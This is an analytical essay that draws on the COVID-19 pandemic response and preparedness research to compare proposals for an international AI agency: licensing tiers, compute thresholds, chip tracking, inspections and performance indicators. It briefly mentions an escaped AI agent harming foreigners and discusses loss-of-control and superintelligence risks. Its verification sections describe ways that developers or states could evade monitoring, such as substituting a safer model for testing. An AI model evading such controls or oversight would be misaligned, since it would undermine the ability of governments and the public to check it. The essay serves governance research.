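In 2020 WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs the first weeks from interviews, published studies and WHO's internal documents.

| Date | Event |
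|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a patient's sample to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
| 3 January | WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and China describes 44 cases |
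| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A full genome sequence becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts say publicly that the virus spreads between people; WHO's first mission to Wuhan begins |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and is split |
| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
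| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December, none of them a notification from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had seen media reports, emailed to ask about it. WHO's monitoring system picked up a translated news story. Its office in China noticed a bulletin on the Wuhan health commission's website.

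China's answer on 3 January met the 24-hour deadline for verification, but more important information came late. Nine days passed between the first sequencing of the genome and its publication. The Panel found that there were signs by the end of December that the virus was probably spreading between people, about three weeks before Chinese experts confirmed it. The World's *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021) cites an Associated Press investigation that found WHO repeatedly praised China in public while its officials complained in private that China was stalling. WHO may have feared that it would lose what little access it had if it criticized China.

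The Panel judged that WHO alerted governments quickly but was too cautious about what it told them. WHO could have advised them to assume, until evidence showed otherwise, that the new respiratory virus was spreading between people. The outbreak also probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. The Panel put much of the blame on the regulations, which it thought limited how quickly WHO could act.

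The Panel was harsher about governments. It called February 2020 "a lost month" because most of them did little after the declaration. Many leaders didn't appreciate the threat, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Among the 28 countries the Panel reviewed, those that acted early did much better, while the worst performers denied the danger or delayed.

WHO declared the emergency perhaps eight days late, but it didn't use the word "pandemic" for another 41 days, and many governments acted only after that. If unchecked cases double every five days (a round number for illustration), they triple in eight days and grow nearly 300-fold in 41. Giving WHO more power to raise the alarm would therefore have gained little time unless governments also responded to it.

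Most governments ignored the strongest warning WHO could legally give, and they might have ignored a more detailed one too. It is therefore hard to accept the Panel's belief that its recommendations as a whole would have stopped the pandemic, even though they include better national coordination and more money for preparedness.

### How to score a country's readiness

Before the pandemic, governments had several measures of how well they would cope with one. One was the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review that WHO introduced in 2016. A country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on around 50 indicators, which cover subjects such as laboratories, vaccination and emergency planning. Foreign experts then visit for about a week and agree on final scores with their hosts. By the time of the Panel's report, 98 countries had taken part. States must also send WHO a yearly self-assessment, and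 their average score was 64 out of 100.

The Global Health Security Index scores countries mostly from public documents, so it doesn't need a government's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published it in October 2019, covering 195 countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes its six categories: prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and vulnerability to biological threats.

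The United States ranked first in the index, with 83.5 out of 100, but later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. It had scored zero for public confidence in government, but averaging hid this in the overall score.

### Did the scores predict deaths?

Most early studies found that countries with higher preparedness scores didn't have better outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations are weak, and they are the opposite of what good preparedness should produce, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Countries with higher scores also didn't reliably detect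 their first case sooner.

Reported deaths are a poor measure, however, because well-prepared countries count deaths more completely. Suppose a high-scoring country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, while a low-scoring one has 1,200 and records half. The reported figures would be 900 and 600, so the country with fewer deaths would look worse. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones.

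*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems in turn. It estimated how death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case varied with the index among countries with similar incomes. A ratio below 1 means better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

| Death rate | Ratio for each 10% increase in the index | Range of uncertainty |
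|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, each 10% increase in the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the uncertainty range just includes no effect. The association was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84, and stronger still for detection scores from the Joint External Evaluation, at 0.73.

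The relationship between index scores and deaths also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain and found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and deaths per person early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths, as the index's designers would have expected. The virus may have reached busy, well-connected countries first, and preparation may have helped later, for instance through vaccination. However, the sample is small and the countries are fairly similar.

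Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, can be measured without relying on countries to record causes of death. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but that this link nearly disappeared from 2022 to 2024. The link also weakened when the study compared countries only with others of similar wealth, so the index may partly measure wealth.

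Even studies that correct for age and under-reporting disagree. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated infections, and deaths per infection, in 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between either measure and countries' scores on the index or the Joint External Evaluation, but infections were lower where people had more trust in their government and in one another. A year later, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher index scores had lower age-adjusted excess mortality. This result held with one research institute's estimates of excess deaths, but not with WHO's or *The Economist*'s.

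The early finding that preparation made things worse almost certainly came from differences in how countries counted deaths. Preparedness scores probably contain some information about how a country will do, but too little to rank countries by. An index of AI readiness would have the same problem if evaluators tested it against reported incidents, because the states with the best monitoring would report the most.

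The Panel recommended holding exercises every year and promptly fixing the weaknesses they expose. An AI body could similarly send national authorities a realistic, unannounced report of a fictional breach and time how long they took to find the right people and warn the likely victims. This would test how quickly officials respond, but not whether a president would listen to them.

### What governments changed

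Governments have adopted the Panel's ideas selectively. The ones that would have given WHO more power over them did worst.

| Proposal in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| WHO can publish outbreak information without a government's approval | Members have not granted this general power |
| WHO can visit outbreak sites at short notice | Visits still need consent |
| The director-general serves one seven-year term | Five-year terms remain, with one re-election possible |
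| Members' fees cover two-thirds of WHO's base budget | Members agreed in 2022 to aim for half by 2030–31 |
| States adopt a pandemic convention | Adopted in 2025, but nobody can sign it yet |

PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* doubted that countries would let WHO send investigators without permission, and so far they have not.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of member states will oversee implementation, but it must be "non-punitive". Members rejected a proposal to let WHO issue an alert before an event became an emergency.

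Amendments bind every state that doesn't reject them within ten months. This procedure is much faster than waiting for nearly 200 ratifications, and an AI agreement could copy it for technical rules such as compute thresholds. But states can still opt out, and eleven rejected the 2025 changes, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of the eleven said they first needed their parliaments' approval, so they may join later.

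WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. It has no legal force yet because states cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains. Developed countries want users to be able to access genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Countries that supply the samples would then have no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that negotiators now aim to finish the annex by May 2027.

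The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and left a year later. It had been the largest funder, contributing about $1.28 billion in 2022–23. Members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, even after raising their fees by 20%. WHO planned to shrink its staff by nearly a quarter by mid-2026, leaving fewer people to read the outbreak reports that the regulations still require from states.

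### Incentives for reporting AI incidents

The Panel observed that public health officials, from local to international level, see only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak that could spread. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the world was punishing the country for good science.

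A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what reporting rules have to overcome. A state that reports an incident loses a certain amount from other countries' reactions. A state that conceals it loses nothing if the secret holds, but pays if someone finds out. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above

loss from reporting / loss if others find out

| Loss from reporting | Loss if others find out | Chance of discovery needed |
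|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 15 | 67% |
| 5 | 15 | 33% |

WHO's situation is close to the first row, because it can neither punish concealment nor protect a state that reports. Adding a penalty for concealment moves a state to the second row, and getting other countries to treat honest reporters less harshly moves it to the third. The calculation leaves out the domestic harm from a hidden outbreak and the value of foreign help, both of which favour reporting. These incentives may be much weaker for AI, because an escaped agent may harm only foreigners, as in the Medicare breach, whereas an epidemic hurts the country where it starts.

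The people who first notice a problem also need protection. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. He died of it a month later, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand in March. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI reporting scheme could offer engineers and outside evaluators similar terms for honest mistakes, without excusing a company that ignored known dangers.

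A reporting body also needs sources that the state or company does not control. Such sources worked well for WHO, which heard of the outbreak within a day of Wuhan's notices to hospitals. For AI, the equivalents would be victims, cloud providers, security firms and employees. But outsiders could see that people in Wuhan were ill long before they had the virus's genome, and the victim of an AI intrusion may know about the break-in without knowing that a model carried it out. Independent reports can establish that something happened, but explaining it usually takes the developer's records, so the body also needs a right to demand them.

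WHO's rules on publication are less restrictive than critics often suggest. WHO generally can't share a state's own report with other governments until certain conditions are met, such as WHO having declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. Information from unofficial sources is less protected, and WHO is supposed to share it with other states while seeking verification. Once WHO has shared a state's report with other governments, it can also publish the report if the event is already publicly known and people need reliable information.

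Treating the two kinds of information differently gives states a reason to report first, and an AI body could strengthen that reason. If a developer or its government reported an incident, the body might keep the details confidential for a set period while the developer fixed the problem and warned the victims. If the body learned of it from someone else, it could publish at once without asking the state. In both cases it should be free to warn people in immediate danger and to withhold technical details that would help someone repeat the attack.

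## Designs for an international AI agency

No agency has power over frontier AI developers worldwide, but researchers have been drafting designs for one since 2023. These range from an agency that would help governments test models to an arrangement that would let states attack a data centre as a last resort.

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists know about the benefits and risks, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers models and computing power for safety work. Each has its own difficulty. For example, the Collaborative may share dangerous systems along with useful ones, and the Safety Project could draw researchers away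 from the companies that most need them.

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models in their review *International AI Institutions*:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- joint research
- distributing benefits or access

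The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue now help build consensus, but no global AI body enforces rules or handles emergencies. Maas and Villalobos left open whether a new institution should decide by consensus or majority, and how it should update its mandate. Some later designs also leave these questions open.

### Standards without licences

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency but don't supply one. The agency they propose would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build their own regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier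 risks. It would not license every model.

They would start with a coalition of willing states rather than wait for the United States and China, whose membership they think will be essential in the long run. Their candidates for the coalition include Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They see AI mainly as a contest between public authority and private companies, and only secondarily as one between East and West.

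This agency would be the easiest to start, because members would give up almost nothing. But few frontier developers are based in member countries. Mistral is French and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the others are American or Chinese. The agency would therefore depend on companies' goodwill for access, much as OpenAI's embedded evaluators do. Understandably for a newspaper article, Chesterman and Hall's piece doesn't discuss inspections, voting or penalties, so most of the design still has to be worked out.

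### Licences, chips and joint laboratories

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, go much further. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would first sign a convention with broad aims, then negotiate separate protocols, so a quarrel over sharing AI's profits need not delay the safety rules. The safety protocol would have four tiers:

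| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the model |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the model until adequate safeguards exist |

A Council would make the political decisions, a Commission would assess the science, an Agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an Adjudicator would hear disputes. A joint laboratory is supposed to remove the pressure on competing companies to cut corners. But it also revives the tyranny objection in its strongest form, because one international system would control both the rules and the only laboratory allowed to exceed them.

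Tiers based on risk don't go out of date as compute thresholds do, but someone has to estimate a model's risk before it exists. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the usual limit for nuclear plants, a chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious reasonable estimates. Experts disagree so widely about AI that this rule could put nearly every new model in the highest-risk tier.

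Belfield proposes building up to an agency in stages. Companies would first notify their own government before a frontier training run, then also submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval. An international agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and try out inspections only after it had developed common safeguards. His chip agreement, a form of jurisdictional certification, would begin by giving each advanced chip a unique identity number, then add random audits and later security features on the chips themselves.

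Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would gradually take over the largest training runs. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Allied governments such as Britain's and Japan's may well agree, but China's might ask why it should admit inspectors while its main rival pools resources with its allies, especially as Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last in his sequence.

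### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Four of its researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban the development of any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, possibly for decades. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so they propose low limits:

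| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Declaration, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with rare exceptions |

The ban on further training of an existing model would begin at 10²³ operations. These limits are well below the current frontier. Under them, developers could not have trained DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

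The treaty would rely mainly on controlling hardware. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on specific uses, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, could continue.

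MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty governed by an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and initially include only the United States and China. A technical body could monitor training, pause a run with alarming results and propose new thresholds, but either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later, but until the Council admitted more members, a laboratory in Kenya, for example, could not train a medium-sized model without the consent of both the United States and China.

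Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They argue that without it, as few as one to ten people might control superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer licensing and testing to a ban that might last decades.

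The treaty's drafters also concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest beginning with promises not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then adding communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and verified limits. The United States and China took a step of this kind in 2026 with their incident channel, but nothing suggests that either intends to accept a ban. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the text as an illustration and says that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

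| | Chesterman and Hall | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power delegated | Evidence, standards, help for regulators | Licensing standards, monitoring, a joint laboratory | Safeguards and checks on national rules | Approving and stopping training |
| First members | Willing states | A core group | States with AI safety institutes | United States and China |
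| Trigger | Not specified | Assessed risk | 10²⁶ operations, rising over time | 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, falling if necessary |
| Verification | Not specified | Monitoring of states and firms | Usage reports, audits, chip registry | Resident inspectors, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Council decides, sanctions possible | No imports of advanced chips | Sanctions, then cyber or military action |
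| Review | Not specified | Commission updates risk levels | Trials before expansion | Conference every three years |

### Thresholds that rise or fall

Belfield's threshold would rise over time so that it covers only the newest and largest models, but a threshold meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was a forerunner of MIRI's draft. *Taking control* (2023) proposed regulation above one threshold and a ban above a higher one, and an international body would update both as algorithms improved. Proposals differ on where the threshold should start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one plan that would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and another that would do so from 10²⁴. Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ is a thousand times the lower figure.

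Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to their ban and assumes that 16 unmonitored chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for what 10²⁴ achieves at signing | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
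| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could train such a model without crossing even the monitoring threshold. The technical body could keep lowering its limits but would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. If the restrictions halved the pace of improvement, the model would escape monitoring after about eight years instead of four. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold. A treaty meant to last decades would therefore need to halt this research almost completely, even in small groups with ordinary computers.

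The chip limit also has a gap from the start, because at the same speed 16 chips would pass 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²³ in about six months. The limit makes the highest threshold hard to cross in secret, but inspectors would need other evidence to enforce the lower ones.

A rising threshold such as Belfield's suits risks that come mainly from the newest systems, as loss of control probably does, but it works poorly for biological misuse. If training a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10²⁶ operations today, training an equally dangerous one may take about 10²⁵ in two years, and the rules would no longer cover it.

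### What inspectors could check

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), most methods for verifying an AI agreement would first need years of research. But physical access can often make up for missing technology, so what inspectors can verify depends largely on how much access governments allow.

| What to verify | Available now or nearly so | Needs research | Main weakness |
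|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Counting, cameras, sales records | Chips that prove their own location | Chips that nobody declared |
| What a data centre is doing | Resident inspectors, slow outside connections | Tamper-proof processors that check the work | Several small sites working together |
| Whether a training declaration is true | Reading code and records on site | Repeating parts of the work on computers that both sides trust | Missing or false records |
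| What a model can do | Tests on site | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Tests that miss dangerous abilities |
| Whether a secret project exists | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | AI systems that both sides trust to examine secrets | Fear, and staff who know only their own part |

Servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their signals. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer reply from an approved site. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, because developers can spread training across many buildings but only a few companies make the chips.

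Checking what the chips do is harder. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips must show that it did not carry out a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The chips could have worked a total of 21.6 million hours in that time, and the banned run would take about 0.7 million. Inspectors would therefore have to account for about 97% of the hours to rule out the run. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, 68% would be enough. Even 97% is too little if sites can cooperate, because ten such centres with only 1% of their hours unexplained could together have completed three banned runs.

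Inspectors could check the centre's log by repeating a random sample of its work, but this requires a computer that neither side can use to steal the other's secrets. A cruder method is to give the chips within a group fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be nearly useless for training a model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart use groups of 128 chips as an example and think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. But one such group could complete 10²⁴ operations alone in about seven and a half months, so under MIRI's thresholds the groups would have to be smaller or more closely monitored.

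Inspectors who test a model need to know that the developer has not substituted a safer one. A sealed section of a chip could run only code that both sides had approved and confirm that the tested model's weights matched those in use, without revealing them. Early versions of this technology may not withstand a determined government. Even if the technology worked perfectly, a dangerous model could still pass if the tests were poor.

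Whistleblowing requires no new technology and can expose almost any kind of violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A secret project would probably need some of them. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and offer asylum to informants and their families. A government determined to cheat could still keep its researchers from leaving the country.

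Inspectors can monitor the training of models more easily than the use of finished ones. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence through their own research. If models become capable of this, inspectors will have to monitor what they are used for in every large data centre, and nobody yet knows how reliably inspectors could do that.

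### A government refuses an inspection

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations. Partway through, tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, a capability that crosses an agreed threshold. Another state has evidence that the developer is continuing the work at an undeclared site. The host government refuses to let inspectors in, saying they would steal trade secrets.

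| | Scher and colleagues: host not on the Council | Scher and colleagues: host is the United States or China | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the inspection? | Executive Council | Executive Council | Probably the Agency |
| By what vote? | Both powers must agree | The same, so the host can block it | Not specified |
| What appeal? | No outside court | No outside court | Adjudicator advises the Council |
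| What follows refusal? | Loss of chips, sanctions, possibly force | The other power acts alone or withdraws | Council decides on enforcement |

Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body could order the developer to pause the declared run, unless a Council member vetoed the order. The state with evidence of the second site could ask the host for an explanation. The host would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask the Council for a "challenge inspection". Once the Council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could arrive in about a week, which is enough time for the host to delete files but hardly enough to move thousands of chips unnoticed.

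Both the host and the complaining state would have to approve the inspectors, so the host could delay an inspection by rejecting names. If the host refused entry, the Council could find a violation, demand that it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes. The host could not appeal to an outside court.

If the host is China or the United States, the procedure fails at the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. China and the United States would have some protection without a vote, because each would have inspectors at the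 other's declared sites and would notice if they were sent home, but there would be no such inspectors at undeclared sites.

Any member with credible evidence could also take protective action itself, but except in an emergency it would have to try milder measures first. The Council would judge afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but since it decides by consensus, it seems unable to condemn either of its founding members. Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force anyway and that explicit limits make abuse less likely. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as a precedent, but stress that precedents show only that something is possible. Inspectors lost most of their access to Iran after those strikes, which suggests that bombing can undermine inspections.

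In the framework convention, the Commission would assess the model's risk, and the Agency would monitor the host, which has a duty to cooperate. If the host refused, the Agency could recommend penalties, and the Adjudicator could hear the dispute and advise the Council. A neutral finding would be valuable to governments whose own intelligence services could not check the accusation, or that have none. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no deadlines or voting rule, and they acknowledge that verification and enforcement need more work. If the Council includes the host and decides by consensus, the host can block any penalty, while under a two-thirds majority rule it would need other members' votes to do so.

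A stronger procedure could combine MIRI's deadlines, the framework convention's Adjudicator and the chemical convention's default. The United States and China would be the hardest to persuade, because they would lose the veto that makes MIRI's treaty relatively safe for them to sign.

### How each design would judge its agency

MIRI's draft requires a review conference every three years to assess whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. All members could attend, but only the Council could amend the treaty. The draft has no indicators or outside auditor. If nobody had built a superintelligence after three years, the conference could not tell whether the treaty had worked or the technology had proved harder than expected. The technical body would also test permitted models to see whether its thresholds were still low enough. This is a useful check, but the body would be assessing its own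 thresholds, and the details would be secret by default.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues include a general mechanism for reviewing implementation but don't say how to judge the Agency. Their nuclear comparison suggests a target for risk, but confirming a rate below one in 10,000 a year from experience alone would take about 30,000 years without an incident. Belfield wants governments to know about every frontier training run in their territory and to have assessed its risk. A regulator can count these runs, but it could report that all of them had been assessed while missing a secret one. Chesterman and Hall don't propose any measures of performance.

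### A minimal scorecard

Six indicators would cover the main things an AI agency should be able to show, whichever design governments choose. The agency, the developers or their governments could manipulate each one.

| Indicator | What to measure | How someone could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of frontier computing power under the agency's rules | Define "frontier" to leave out absent developers | Outsiders decide who counts |
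| Access | Share of requested visits and tests that took place in full and on time | Request only what hosts will grant | Choose some sites at random |
| Time to report | Days from incident to discovery, and from discovery to report | Postpone the official discovery, or call the incident a research finding | Compare with reports from victims |
| Seeded detection | Share of planted dangers found, and false alarms | Plant easy ones, or leak which models contain them | A separate team designs the tests and changes them often |
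| Corrections | Share of serious flaws that developers fixed by the deadline | Split easy flaws into many and downgrade hard ones | Outsiders rate severity first and retest afterwards |
| Independent review | Share of recommendations carried out, and of requested files that reviewers saw | Hire friendly reviewers or ask them narrow questions | Rival member states choose reviewers jointly |

The agency's coverage should be measured by computing power rather than the number of companies. If eight of ten frontier developers belong to the scheme, counting companies gives 80% coverage. But if the two outsiders own 60% of the computing power, the agency covers only 40%. Measuring computing power would still miss undeclared chips, so the agency should publish its estimate as a range.

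An average can hide the most important refusal. An agency that completes 48 of 50 inspections has a 96% access rate, even if the other two were the only sites where it suspected a secret training run. The agency should list each refusal with the host's reason. It should also record which sites its inspectors consider most important before it requests access, because managers could otherwise improve the score by dropping difficult requests.

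Seeded tests are the hardest of the six for developers to manipulate, because they test the agency's own evaluators. But the evaluators may learn the habits of the team that plants the dangers. If their detection rate rises from 70% to 95% over three years but falls back to 70% when a new team takes over the planting, they have mostly learned to recognise the old team's work.

Reviewers need to be able to publish their findings without an agency veto, except for details that would help someone build a weapon. MIRI's design would make this difficult because its technical body would share all its information with the American and Chinese governments but release test details to others only when its director-general thought it necessary. Smaller members would have to trust the two governments' account of how well the system was working.

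A voluntary agency like Chesterman and Hall's could start recording most of these figures without a treaty. Willing developers could share reporting times and accept retests, and the agency could run seeded tests on its own staff. But its access rate would mean little, because companies that expected to refuse access would not have joined.
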